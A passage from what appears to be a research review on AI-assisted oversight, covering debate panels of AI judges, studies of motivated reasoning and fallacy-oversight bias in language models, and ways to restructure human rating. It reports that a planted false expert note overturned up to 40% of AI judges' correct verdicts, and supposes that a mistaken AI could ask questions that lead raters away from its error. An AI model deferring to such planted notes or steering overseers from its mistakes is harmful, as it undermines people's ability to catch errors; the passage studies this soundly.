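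AI judges on a panel can share mistakes too, especially if they are all copies of the same model. Expanding panels from three members to seven produced no significant improvement. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, members in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. But in panels that mixed several models, minority members gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

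Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered the accuracy of the uniform ones. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from using different models. Three or four of the seven judges in each panel were assigned a false belief, which is a harsher test than most companies would face.

AI judges may also lack human biases without being good judges. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models. The original experiments, with 8,558 participants, studied motivated reasoning, or processing information in a way that leads to a conclusion one wants. In one, people moved toward their party's position on an energy law if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation.

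The models didn't reproduce these patterns. Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions for people and for each model, then compared the rankings using a measure on which 1 means they are identical. The highest value for any model in any of the four experiments was 0.53, and several were close to zero or negative. The models' ratings of argument strength also matched people's poorly, and some models often declined to give an opinion, so a company can't use these models to predict how biased raters will behave. The results also don't show that the models' judgments are sound, because a model that reacts differently from people may have different biases.

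One bias found in AI judges closely resembles belief bias. *BiasScope* (2026) calls it fallacy-oversight bias and defines it as a tendency to check only whether the final conclusion is correct and overlook fallacies in the reasoning. A judge with this bias gives high scores to flawed arguments for the answer it takes to be correct, even when that answer is false, just as a mistaken rater would.

Letting an AI judge check the facts for itself doesn't fully correct for prior belief. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to inspect another AI's work, along with a false note reporting an expert's assessment of it. Depending on the judge and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In many cases the judge inspected the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Simple countermeasures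 reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Changing the order and form of the task

Companies could also keep human raters but change what they see and when. Several such changes look promising, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from cases where a wrong AI rationale matches what the evaluator already believes.

The simplest step is to record what raters think before they see the AI's answer. A company can then separate a rater's starting belief from what her check of the argument added, as in the earlier example with odds. It can also avoid panels made up mostly of people who already believed the conclusion. Both debate experiments recorded everyone's first answer, so they can't show whether recording it changed people's final verdicts.

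Having raters write down an answer first could make matters worse if they feel committed to it. Research on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have already considered, suggests a partial remedy. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer showed in 2000 that an anchor had less influence on experts who listed arguments against it. A company could likewise ask raters for one reason their first answer might be wrong. But the experts were arguing against someone else's number, and people may find it harder to argue against their own judgment.

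Another option is to hide the answer until the rater has judged each step of the reasoning. She would then have less chance to excuse a weak step because she likes the conclusion. This would work best for calculations and long chains of inference. It would do little for the argument about summer, because its premises already reveal the conclusion. In the syllogism experiments, people who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion still often followed their beliefs over logic, so changing the order may not be enough.

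Ha and Kim (2024) showed people an AI's results with explanations and varied the type of explanation and the strategy for reducing bias. Giving users information in advance reduced their confirmation bias toward the AI. This gives some support to methods that prepare people before they see an answer, but it doesn't show that hiding the answer would work. Textual explanations also produced more trust than visual ones, which is useful only if the AI is reliable.

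An AI can also phrase its explanation as a question. Instead of stating that the distance argument is wrong, it might ask which season Australia should have in July if the argument were right. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people, who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Participants recognized flawed statements significantly more often when the AI asked questions than when it gave ordinary explanations or no feedback. This result is especially relevant because participants likely already had opinions about the statements.

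However, the AI in that experiment was always correct, so it could direct people's attention to real flaws. An AI that has made a mistake may ask questions that lead people away from the mistake. Recchia and colleagues' participants were no better at catching GPT-4's errors when it wrote questions to help them check its answers. Questions from a second model that argues against the first, as in a debate, might work better. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design example based partly on the 2023 experiment, warns that measures against overreliance on AI can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.
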